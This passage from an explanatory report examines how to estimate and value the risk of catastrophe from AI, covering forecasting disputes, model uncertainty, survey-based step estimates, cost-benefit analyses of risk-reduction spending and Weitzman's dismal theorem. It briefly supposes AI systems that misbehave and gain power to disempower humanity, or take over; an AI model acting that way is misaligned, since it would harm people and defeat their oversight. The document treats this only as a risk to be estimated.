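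Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers are still making estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that restricting AI development would increase existential risk, a judgement that has no reference class or theory behind it either. Words like "negligible" hide such judgements and mean different things to different readers.

Numbers also make contradictions easier to find. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the American power grid, and says that if this happened, she would raise her estimate to one in 1,000. But her present estimate should be at least 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what she said. The contradiction would have been harder to notice if she had only called both events very unlikely.

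The defenders add that forecasts can be useful even without a clear precedent, because people revise them as evidence arrives. The average forecast on the website Metaculus for a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators still disagreed. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question had an answer within months, and the warning signs were familiar. Forecasters can earn trust in the same way on near-term questions about AI, such as how fast it improves or whether it enables a major cyberattack. A good record on those questions would add some credibility to their estimates of extinction, but much less than it would add to their next forecast about AI progress.

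### When the argument itself may be wrong

An estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way of allowing for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and these possibilities don't overlap, so

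P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X | A) for the probability of X given A, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An argument that a catastrophe is unlikely gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a mistake then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the risk. The total is about 10,000 times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. To keep the total below one in a million, someone would need to be more than 99.99% sure of the argument.

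This *model uncertainty* lowers high estimates in the same way that it raises low ones, though people usually cite it as a reason to take small risks more seriously. Suppose an argument concludes that AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone, but there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5%. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 47.5%. The formula is a weighted average, so it always pulls the estimate toward the risk that would remain if the argument were flawed.

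The argument doesn't help us estimate that risk, P(X | not A). Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can calculate the chance of its own failure or the risk if it fails, so anyone who follows this advice ends up guessing. It's easy to guess too high. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to put the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. A flaw in an argument that something is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous, so the 1% in the example above needs its own defence.

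### Averaging over uncertain steps

Many estimates of AI risk come from multiplying the probabilities of several steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six such steps. Their average estimates were 97.2% for strong incentives to build the AI systems, 72.8% for safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and 57% for a misbehaving system gaining enough power to disempower humanity. Multiplying the averages for all six steps gives 18.7%.

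Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the results, was 1.6%. The results cluster at the low end because a single low answer makes the whole product small, even if the other five are 100%.

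Bates presents 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk, but an expected-value calculation needs the simple average of the possible risks. If there is an even chance that the risk is 20% and an even chance that it is 0.1%, the geometric mean is 1.4%, but the probability of catastrophe is the simple average, 10.05%. Spreading out the uncertainty about independent steps doesn't change the simple average, and Bates accepts that it stays at around 15% in the simulations. He also grants that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds. His more useful point is that an average of 15% may describe a world that is probably fairly safe but might be very dangerous. If so, research that showed which is true would be extremely valuable, because the right policies for the two cases are so different.

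The method also assumes that the steps are independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming six stages with a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and one likely mistake was ignoring that a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was also more likely to survive the later ones. If AI systems turn out to be hard to make safe, they may also be hard to contain. In that case, multiplying the average answers makes the risk look smaller than it is. Bates acknowledges that his method breaks down when steps are correlated.

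### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes that experts report more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star. But we know of only one star on six sides, so the evidence for a star supports a probability of only 1/6, which Lohn calls the *Belief*. The only evidence against a star is the two blank sides, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which he calls the *Plausibility*. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides we haven't seen.

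Lohn would have experts divide their confidence among catastrophe (C), no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), with the three adding up to 1. Belief is then C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N). An expert who says 25% might mean C = 0.25 and N = 0.75, with no ignorance, or C = 0.001 and N = 0.003, with ignorance at 0.996. In the second case the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, but there is hardly any evidence for it.

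The two groups whose estimates differed 250-fold could still agree about the evidence for catastrophe, C, and disagree only about the evidence that AI is safe, N. If both put C at 0.0005, the sceptics would reach their 0.1% with an N of 0.4995, and the concerned group would reach 25% with an N of 0.0015. Lohn doesn't think this happened, since the concerned group also gave positive reasons for expecting disaster, but nobody asked either group the questions that would settle it.

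Lohn acknowledges problems with the proposal. Experts would still be guessing, and they have less practice with these quantities than with probabilities. The results also depend heavily on the analyst's choices. For example, if two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe, and the analyst treats the rest of their confidence as ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If she instead treats the rest as confidence that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another.

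The two numbers also don't determine how much to spend. An expected-value calculation needs a single probability, and a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7% allows any value in between, so the results can differ almost a thousandfold. A precautionary argument might use the Plausibility instead, since it needs only a harm that the evidence doesn't rule out. But when there is no evidence either way, any disaster has a Plausibility of 100%, even one that nobody has reason to expect.

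## What does government cost-benefit analysis recommend?

When an American agency considers a new braking standard for trucks, its economists estimate how many deaths the standard would prevent, put a dollar value on preventing them and compare the total with the cost. The same method, *cost-benefit analysis*, can be applied to programmes meant to reduce AI risk. It requires an estimate of how far a programme would lower the risk, but not of how many people might live over the next billion years, because counting the people alive now is enough.

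### How agencies value a risk of death

The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is based on people's *willingness to pay*, the most they would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $14.2 million. This doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for that amount. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes have risen.

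Economists learn what people would pay either by asking them or by watching what they do. Shulman and Thornley's examples of such behavior are spending on bike helmets and airbags, and the extra wages employers pay for dangerous jobs, such as servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wages, and European agencies tend to rely on surveys.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life (VSL) to their proposed package of measures. They start from Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of at least one global catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying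 in a car accident.

The package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Its claimed reduction in risk, 0.1 percentage points, is about one-eighteenth of the total risk.

1. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population will be under 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9, if everyone is equally at risk.
2. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
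3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest VSL in DOT's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Agencies discount future benefits. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion today.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, and the package would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.062 percentage points. Most of these inputs are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that figure, DOT's main VSL for 2021 ($11.8 million) and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost. They also calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so even with the cautious inputs, the benefit to those people alone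 would exceed the cost.

The margin is smaller if the government values years of life instead of lives. Health economists often use *quality-adjusted life-years*, each equal to one year in full health. At $100,000 each, the package is worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite for medical treatments, it would be worth about half its cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and never had much justification, though they think many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even at that value.

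### The AI part alone

Little of the money is for AI. Of the $319.6 billion in itemized costs, about $300 billion is for pandemics, while nuclear measures and AI safety would each get up to $10 billion. The package could therefore easily pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

On the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion to reduce AI risk would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That would save about 2,800 American lives in expectation. If Ord's 10% is right and the risk is the same every decade, the spending would have to remove only about 0.15% of the decade's AI risk to break even. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 0.05% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 3% of the decade's risk.

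These are low requirements, but nobody has measured whether $10 billion of research and governance work would meet them. Developers might ignore the research, or government money might replace what companies would have spent anyway. The pandemic measures have better evidence. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 happen about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of that pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost, even without counting worse pandemics. AI has not caused a disaster on that scale, so there is no frequency on which to base a similar argument.

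### Why stop at the present generation?

Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations because they think the longtermist argument would justify too much, and not only cuts to pensions and parks. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carried even a very small existential risk. It could build self-sufficient underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else so that they could rebuild civilization after a disaster. Strict regulation might also deprive people now alive of new medicines. Shulman and Thornley also see clear moral objections to imposing such policies on voters who reject them.

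Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay, so the policies it supports seldom cost them much more than the protection is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley also warn longtermists against mixing the two methods by counting future lives to make a project look cheap and then comparing the result with the threshold governments use for present lives. They cite Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on extinction as an example.

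Shulman and Thornley claim that funding every measure that passes the ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would. This is true only if the measures worth funding for the present generation's sake also remove most of the risk that any policy could. The clearest exception is a refuge designed to help humanity recover from a catastrophe, which would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley propose that longtermists persuade the public to want such measures, and that governments fund them to the extent that people are willing to pay.

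### What share of national income?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looks for the best amount to spend, whereas Shulman and Thornley ask whether a given programme is worth its cost. Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans responded by limiting economic activity, and gave up nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) by doing so, though Jones concedes that this may not have been the best response. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that would be more than 5% of GDP a year. But this is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and Jones acknowledges that the right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

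His model takes it for granted that people will develop AI (an earlier paper of his asked how much risk faster growth would justify). A typical person divides her income, y, between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. After a period of some years, there is a single chance, δ(x), that AI kills everyone, and δ falls as x rises. She chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where u(c) is her utility from consumption now, V is the utility of the rest of her life if humanity survives, and β discounts V because it comes later. If she spends anything, the best amount satisfies the *first-order condition*

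u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the utility she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. As long as the right side is larger, she should spend more.

Jones rearranges this as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here s is the share of income she spends on reducing the risk, and v is the discounted value of her remaining life divided by a year's consumption. The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. This is the a in Parson's objection to Posner, and nobody knows its value for AI. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1%, and life is worth $10 million to someone who consumes $56,000 a year (so v is about 180), the product of η, the risk and v is 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP.

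For the full model he needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk, and he assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α governs how quickly spending removes that share. At baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is 50%. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The danger comes after ten years, and future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

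The table shows the recommended share of GDP when he changes one input and keeps the others at baseline.

| Input | Baseline | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5%: spend 8.3% | 2%: spend 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 20%: spend 5.9% | 80%: spend 20.8% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 20%: spend 7.2% | 80%: spend 12.5% |
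| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: spend 8.3% | $15 million: spend 20.2% |
| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5: spend 16.9% | 20: spend 10.2% |

As the third row shows, more effective spending can mean a smaller budget, because less money is needed to remove most of the removable risk. Giving some weight to one future generation of the same size as the present one raises the baseline result to 29.5%.

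Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the initial risk and 0% to 100% for the share of that risk that spending can remove. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, generally because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, which leaves only 1.8% of simulations in between. Each simulation finds the best amount for known inputs. A government has to choose one budget without knowing them, and its best choice could be higher or lower than 8.1%.

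### Checking the 15.8%

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. That is $88,000 per person, even if annual income is taken to be only the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. The spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

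The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, the source of these figures. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he values a life at 180 times one year's consumption and compares this with the cost of only one year of spending. Counting all ten years of cost multiplies the left side of the first-order condition by ten. At the baseline inputs, the first dollar of spending then brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Most of the simulations would also give zero.

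There is still a case for spending after this correction, but it depends more on the inputs. If the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%, the corrected model would recommend spending about 8% of GDP a year. The rough estimate of 1.8% falls to 0.18%, still about $50 billion a year for the United States. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones maintains that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

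After the correction, the rough estimate stays above zero while the baseline falls to zero because they rest on different assumptions about the first dollars spent. If a 1% increase in spending always lowers the risk by the same percentage, spending is extremely effective when the budget is small, since a 1% increase then costs very little. Early spending is less effective in Jones's full formula. At his baseline, the first $10 billion would lower the risk by about 0.00012 percentage points, less than a tenth of what the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package needs to break even. Early research on a neglected problem may well achieve more per dollar than a programme that consumes a large share of GDP, but both Jones's formula and Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points are assumptions.

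Both papers also use a value of a statistical life (VSL) that comes from small risks. This is reasonable for Shulman and Thornley, whose package would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the changes that economists study. Jones is valuing a risk of 1%, a hundred times larger than the usual 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to pay to avoid a 1% risk. Jones's model partly accounts for this, since each further dollar matters more to people as their consumption falls. But the VSL may be too low for a catastrophe, because a worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job expects her family to survive if she dies.

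### Several catastrophes at once

AI competes with other dangers for public money, and this matters when the sums are large. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society can be right not to prevent a catastrophe even when the benefit of preventing it, considered in isolation, exceeds the cost.

In their example, two catastrophes will happen at a future date unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption at that date. Consumption would otherwise be 1 both today and at that date. The utility of consuming C is −1/C, and there is no discounting. If people prevent neither catastrophe, consumption at the later date is 1/4, and total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

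People would give up 40% of their consumption, now and in the future, to prevent either catastrophe if the other still happened. They would give up only 60% to prevent both, because someone who has already sacrificed 40% has less to spare. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, either is worth preventing on its own. But preventing both gives lower welfare (−4.73) than preventing one (−4.62), so society should prevent only one.

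Starting with the worst catastrophe and then deciding about the rest does not always work either. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost. It would be the best choice if society could prevent only one, but the best policy overall is to prevent the other two and not the first.

The ordinary rule still works when projects are few and small compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4% of annual US GDP, so the objection hardly affects their package. The objection would matter for a government that spent 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk and then considered similar programmes for pandemics and nuclear war. Jones notes that his model could include other dangers, but his baseline doesn't.

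Other dangers can also make preventing a particular catastrophe more valuable. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one, and 40% if the other were coming too, because the other would leave them poorer and they would value what they had left more. But if the other catastrophe would kill everyone, preventing an AI catastrophe becomes less valuable, because people have less future to protect.

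### The current American rules

The American rules for these calculations have changed twice since 2023. Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out how agencies should analyse regulations. The 2003 version used discount rates of 3% and 7%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, that version cited values of a statistical life (VSLs) from $1 million to $10 million without choosing one, and advised agencies not to vary the VSL by age.

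OMB replaced this version in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Xie) reports that the new circular set a default discount rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft, and recommended *distributional weighting*, which can give more weight to costs and benefits for poorer people. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 text. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) thinks the 2003 circular still gives useful guidance but was due for improvement. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, suggested a default rate of about 3%.

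The discount rate matters more the further away the catastrophe is. Shulman and Thornley's cautious benefit of $646 billion at 7% becomes $945 billion at 3% and $1.04 trillion at 2%, so their package passes the cost-benefit test at all three rates. But they assume the benefit comes after ten years. At 7%, the package would fail if the benefit came more than about 17 years after the spending, whereas at 2% it would still pass if the benefit came after 58 years.

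The 2003 circular also tells agencies to focus on benefits to American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. Shulman and Thornley's calculation meets this requirement because it counts only American lives. But the restriction could rule out larger projects. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 points would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but could be worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost.

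Circular A-4 would apply to a rule that made AI developers test their models, but not to a budget for safety research, because OMB (2023) assigns the analysis of federal spending to a separate document, Circular A-94. The discount rates that OMB (2026) published in March under Circular A-94 don't apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment, so they would be the wrong ones for such a budget.

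A favourable cost-benefit analysis may not be enough to get a regulation approved. Trump's order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, although it exempts national security regulations. DOT added the requirement to its own procedures in April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement, Rulemaking* (2026). Those procedures also require a cost-benefit analysis for each rule, unless the department explains why the expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary.

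In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a dollar value on the illness and death prevented by its limits on air pollution emissions while it considered other methods. It said the old figures suggested more certainty than it had. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the Clean Air Act doesn't make those limits depend on comparing costs with benefits. Estimates of AI risk are much less certain than estimates of deaths from air pollution. An agency that treated AI the same way would give the cost of a safety rule in dollars but put no dollar value on the lives the rule might save.

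## Do extreme outcomes break cost-benefit analysis?

Cost-benefit analysis of an uncertain danger works only if the expected loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that it can be infinite, a result he called the *dismal theorem*. The theorem assumes that the danger has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as its severity increases. It also assumes that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, with no upper limit. Weitzman was concerned with climate change, where warming of 10°C or more is unlikely but would be ruinous.

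### A simple case

Suppose a disaster divides everyone's consumption by z, a number that is at least 1 and follows a Pareto distribution. The chance that z is greater than x is then 1/xᵃ, and a smaller a means a fatter tail. The chance that people lose more than nine-tenths of their consumption (z greater than 10) is 1 in 1,000 if a is 3 and 1 in 100 if a is 2.

Suppose also that *marginal utility*, the value to people of a little more consumption, rises as zʰ, where h measures their risk aversion. If h is 2, someone whose consumption has halved values an extra dollar four times as much as before. The expected value of a small, guaranteed addition to consumption is then the average of zʰ, which is

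∫₁^∞ zʰ × (a / zᵃ⁺¹) dz = a / (a − h)

as long as a is greater than h. With h = 2, the average is 3 when a is 3, 21 when a is 2.1, and infinite when a is 2. The table shows how much disasters of different sizes contribute.

| Consumption divided by | a = 3 | a = 2.1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.27 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.027 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| More than 1,000 | 0.003 | 10.5 | infinite |

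When a is 2.1, half the total comes from disasters that have about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening and leave people with less than a thousandth of their consumption. A computer simulation with 10,000 random draws would probably include none of them, so its answer would be far too low. Weitzman criticizes climate models for this problem. Telling an exponent of 2.1 from one of 2 would also take an enormous amount of data.

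Marginal utility can be infinite even when the expected loss is finite. With h = 2, utility is −1 divided by consumption, or −z, and its average is −2 when a = 2. The expected loss becomes infinite when a falls to 1.

### How a few observations produce a fat tail

Weitzman derived a fat tail from the way people learn, rather than assuming one. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. This distribution has a thin tail. If people know s, expected marginal utility is e^(h²s²/2). For h = 2, this is e^(2s²), which is about 7 when s is 1 and about 3,000 when s is 2.

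Now suppose people have to estimate s from past observations. Doubling s spreads the same probability over twice the range, so an observation near the middle becomes half as likely. Ten such observations therefore make the larger value about 1,000 times less credible (2¹⁰). Each further doubling of s lowers its credibility by about the same factor, but e^(2s²) grows by larger and larger factors: 400 between s = 1 and s = 2, and 26 billion between s = 2 and s = 4. The average of e^(2s²) over all possible values of s is therefore infinite. More observations make large values of s less credible, but the average stays infinite after any finite number of them.

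The resulting distribution is Student's t. After ten observations, with a standard choice of starting beliefs, the chance of an outcome more than five estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3,700. If people knew the standard deviation, the chance would be about 1 in 3.5 million.

The result depends on the starting beliefs about s. Weitzman's favour no particular scale, but Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, observes that another standard way of representing ignorance makes the probability of large values fall exponentially. In the normal case, that fall is too slow to offset the growth of e^(2s²), but a firm upper limit on s would be enough. William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, thinks the climate record provides something similar. From 400,000 years of ice-core data, he concludes that doubling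 the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by at most about 12°C. Millner replies that limiting temperature does not limit the damage. Many climate models assume that people would still have something to consume even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood.

Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated an exponent of 4.2 for declines of about 15% or more, and 2.4, give or take 0.75, for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem, because with an exponent of 3, h would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply. But judging from his graph, his exponent seems to be the a of the simple case, so h would only have to be 3, which is within the range economists use. The estimates also suggest that the tail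 is fatter among the worst disasters, and even those happened in single countries while the rest of the world carried on.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Nordhaus mainly objects to the assumption that marginal utility rises without limit. Suppose deflecting an asteroid that would destroy everything cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's assumption implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. People don't behave this way, and they accept small risks of death every day.

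Weitzman's own model already assumed a limit, a minimum level of consumption below which things cannot get any worse. He tied this minimum to something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. If h is 2, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption when that value is 100 times consumption per person, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times.

Any such limit makes the expectation finite, but the result can depend heavily on where the limit is set. In the simple case, lowering the minimum from 1% to 0.1% raises expected marginal utility from 10 to 15 when a = 2, but from 199 to 1,999 when a = 1. Weitzman therefore thought that replacing infinity with an arbitrary large number did not solve the underlying problem.

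A limit on marginal utility also means that a fat tail does not always justify spending more than a thin one. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for warming, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. He divides consumption by one plus the warming in degrees and sets relative risk aversion at 2. With no limit, expected marginal utility is 13 for the thin tail and infinite for the fat one. If marginal utility stops rising at 5°C, his formulas give 10.4 for the thin tail and 7.9 for the fat one, because the thin-tailed distribution makes moderate warming more likely. If it stops rising at 15°C, they give 13 for the thin tail and 17 for the fat one.

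Pindyck nonetheless argues that if people face a "near-existential and not totally improbable threat" and can do something about it, they should act, whether or not the probability distribution has a fat tail.

### From an infinite loss to a policy

Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's model includes no policies. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, even an infinite expected loss would be no reason to spend money trying.

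Other economists, whose work Millner reviews, object that an infinite value for the first extra unit of consumption shows only that society should set something aside. A guaranteed reserve keeps future consumption from falling to zero, so each further unit has only a finite value. In the simple case with a = 2 and no discounting, if people could move consumption from today to the future one for one and with certainty, the best amount to move would be about 23% of today's consumption.

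Millner doubts that anyone could guarantee such a reserve, since the catastrophe might destroy it. He assumes instead that spending thins the tail. If some affordable amount thins it enough to make the expected loss finite, the best budget is finite. If no amount does, the expected loss is infinite whatever society spends, and expected utility cannot rank the options in the usual way. Using a damage formula from a well-known climate model and a plausible distribution for warming, he finds that this could happen when h is only 1.5.

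But Millner agrees with Nordhaus and Pindyck that with a different utility function, even fat-tailed risks have a finite expected loss. He therefore thinks economists should ask how a society ought to value a catastrophe. Asking individuals might not settle this, because he shows that even if each person's utility has a lower limit, social welfare may not, since a few very risk-averse people can dominate the total.

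Weitzman wanted economists to study the worst climate outcomes more closely, and to ask what it would cost to make them less likely and how much that spending would reduce their probability. He never advised spending everything on climate change. He later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics (Weitzman, 2011).

### What carries over to AI

The climate economists mentioned AI only in passing. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes to which his theorem might apply. He thought climate change was the most serious of them, but compared it in detail only with genetically modified crops and asteroids. Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement" as an exotic example of an extreme event.

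Few authors have explicitly applied the theorem to AI since then. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, cites a later article by Weitzman on fat tails. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) addresses the related question of how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid human extinction or other catastrophes after an AI takeover. It finds that reducing the risk is worth paying for even if the probability is low.

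Weitzman's point about learning applies at least as well to AI as to climate change. Nobody has observed a system far more capable than people, and AI has no equivalent of the ice cores that record past climate. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to treat a small, uncertain probability of catastrophe as zero.

The infinite expected loss is harder to apply to extinction risk from AI. Weitzman's result comes from uncertainty about the size of the damage, when that damage has no upper limit. Extinction is a single outcome whose probability cannot exceed 1. If the loss has a finite value, the expected loss is finite too, however uncertain the probability is. For example, if the loss is 8 billion lives, the expected loss cannot exceed 8 billion lives. Jones's spending model avoids infinities by giving each life a finite value.

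Millner notes that with the usual utility function and h of 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite, even without a fat tail. If extinction is treated as zero consumption, the expected loss would be infinite in a world with advanced AI, but also in a world without it, where asteroids or nuclear war could still cause extinction. The calculation therefore could not show which world was better, so it would not help anyone decide about AI.

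If the value placed on avoiding extinction is finite, the result depends heavily on its size. Weitzman considers a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times consumption per person and h is 2, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times consumption, they would give up 33%. Standard climate models are little help in choosing the right figure because, as Millner points out, they implicitly measure average welfare and were not designed for changes in population. He prefers a method that adds up how far each person's welfare exceeds a critical level, which gives a total of zero instead of minus infinity if nobody is alive.

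Fat tails may still matter for AI disasters that vary in size, such as cyberattacks that spread between countries. They could also matter for extinction if people count future lives, because nobody knows how many there might be.

The benefits of AI could have a fat tail too. If AI only makes people richer, the usual utility function gives those benefits little weight. With h = 2, unlimited wealth would add only as much utility as halving people's consumption would take away. But AI might also prevent deaths or other catastrophes, and the value of those benefits need not shrink in the same way. If the expected benefit and the expected harm were both infinite, subtracting one from the other would give no answer. Restrictions on AI might also carry extreme risks. Weitzman raises this problem for climate change, where possible remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering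 the climate) may have fat tails too.

Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, avoids these calculations by arguing that some risks of ruin are unacceptable whatever the expected benefit. Anyone who uses expected value still needs to estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk, and the dismal theorem doesn't provide that estimate.

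## How high must the probability be, and what is spent on other rare catastrophes?

How likely an AI catastrophe must be to justify a preventive measure depends on what the measure costs. A cheap measure can be worthwhile even if catastrophe is very unlikely, while an expensive one may need a probability of several percent.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and an action removes a fraction r of that risk. The risk reduction, d, is then r × p. An action is worth taking if d × L is greater than its cost, C, which means it is worth taking if

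p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. It rises with the cost of the action and falls as the action becomes more effective.

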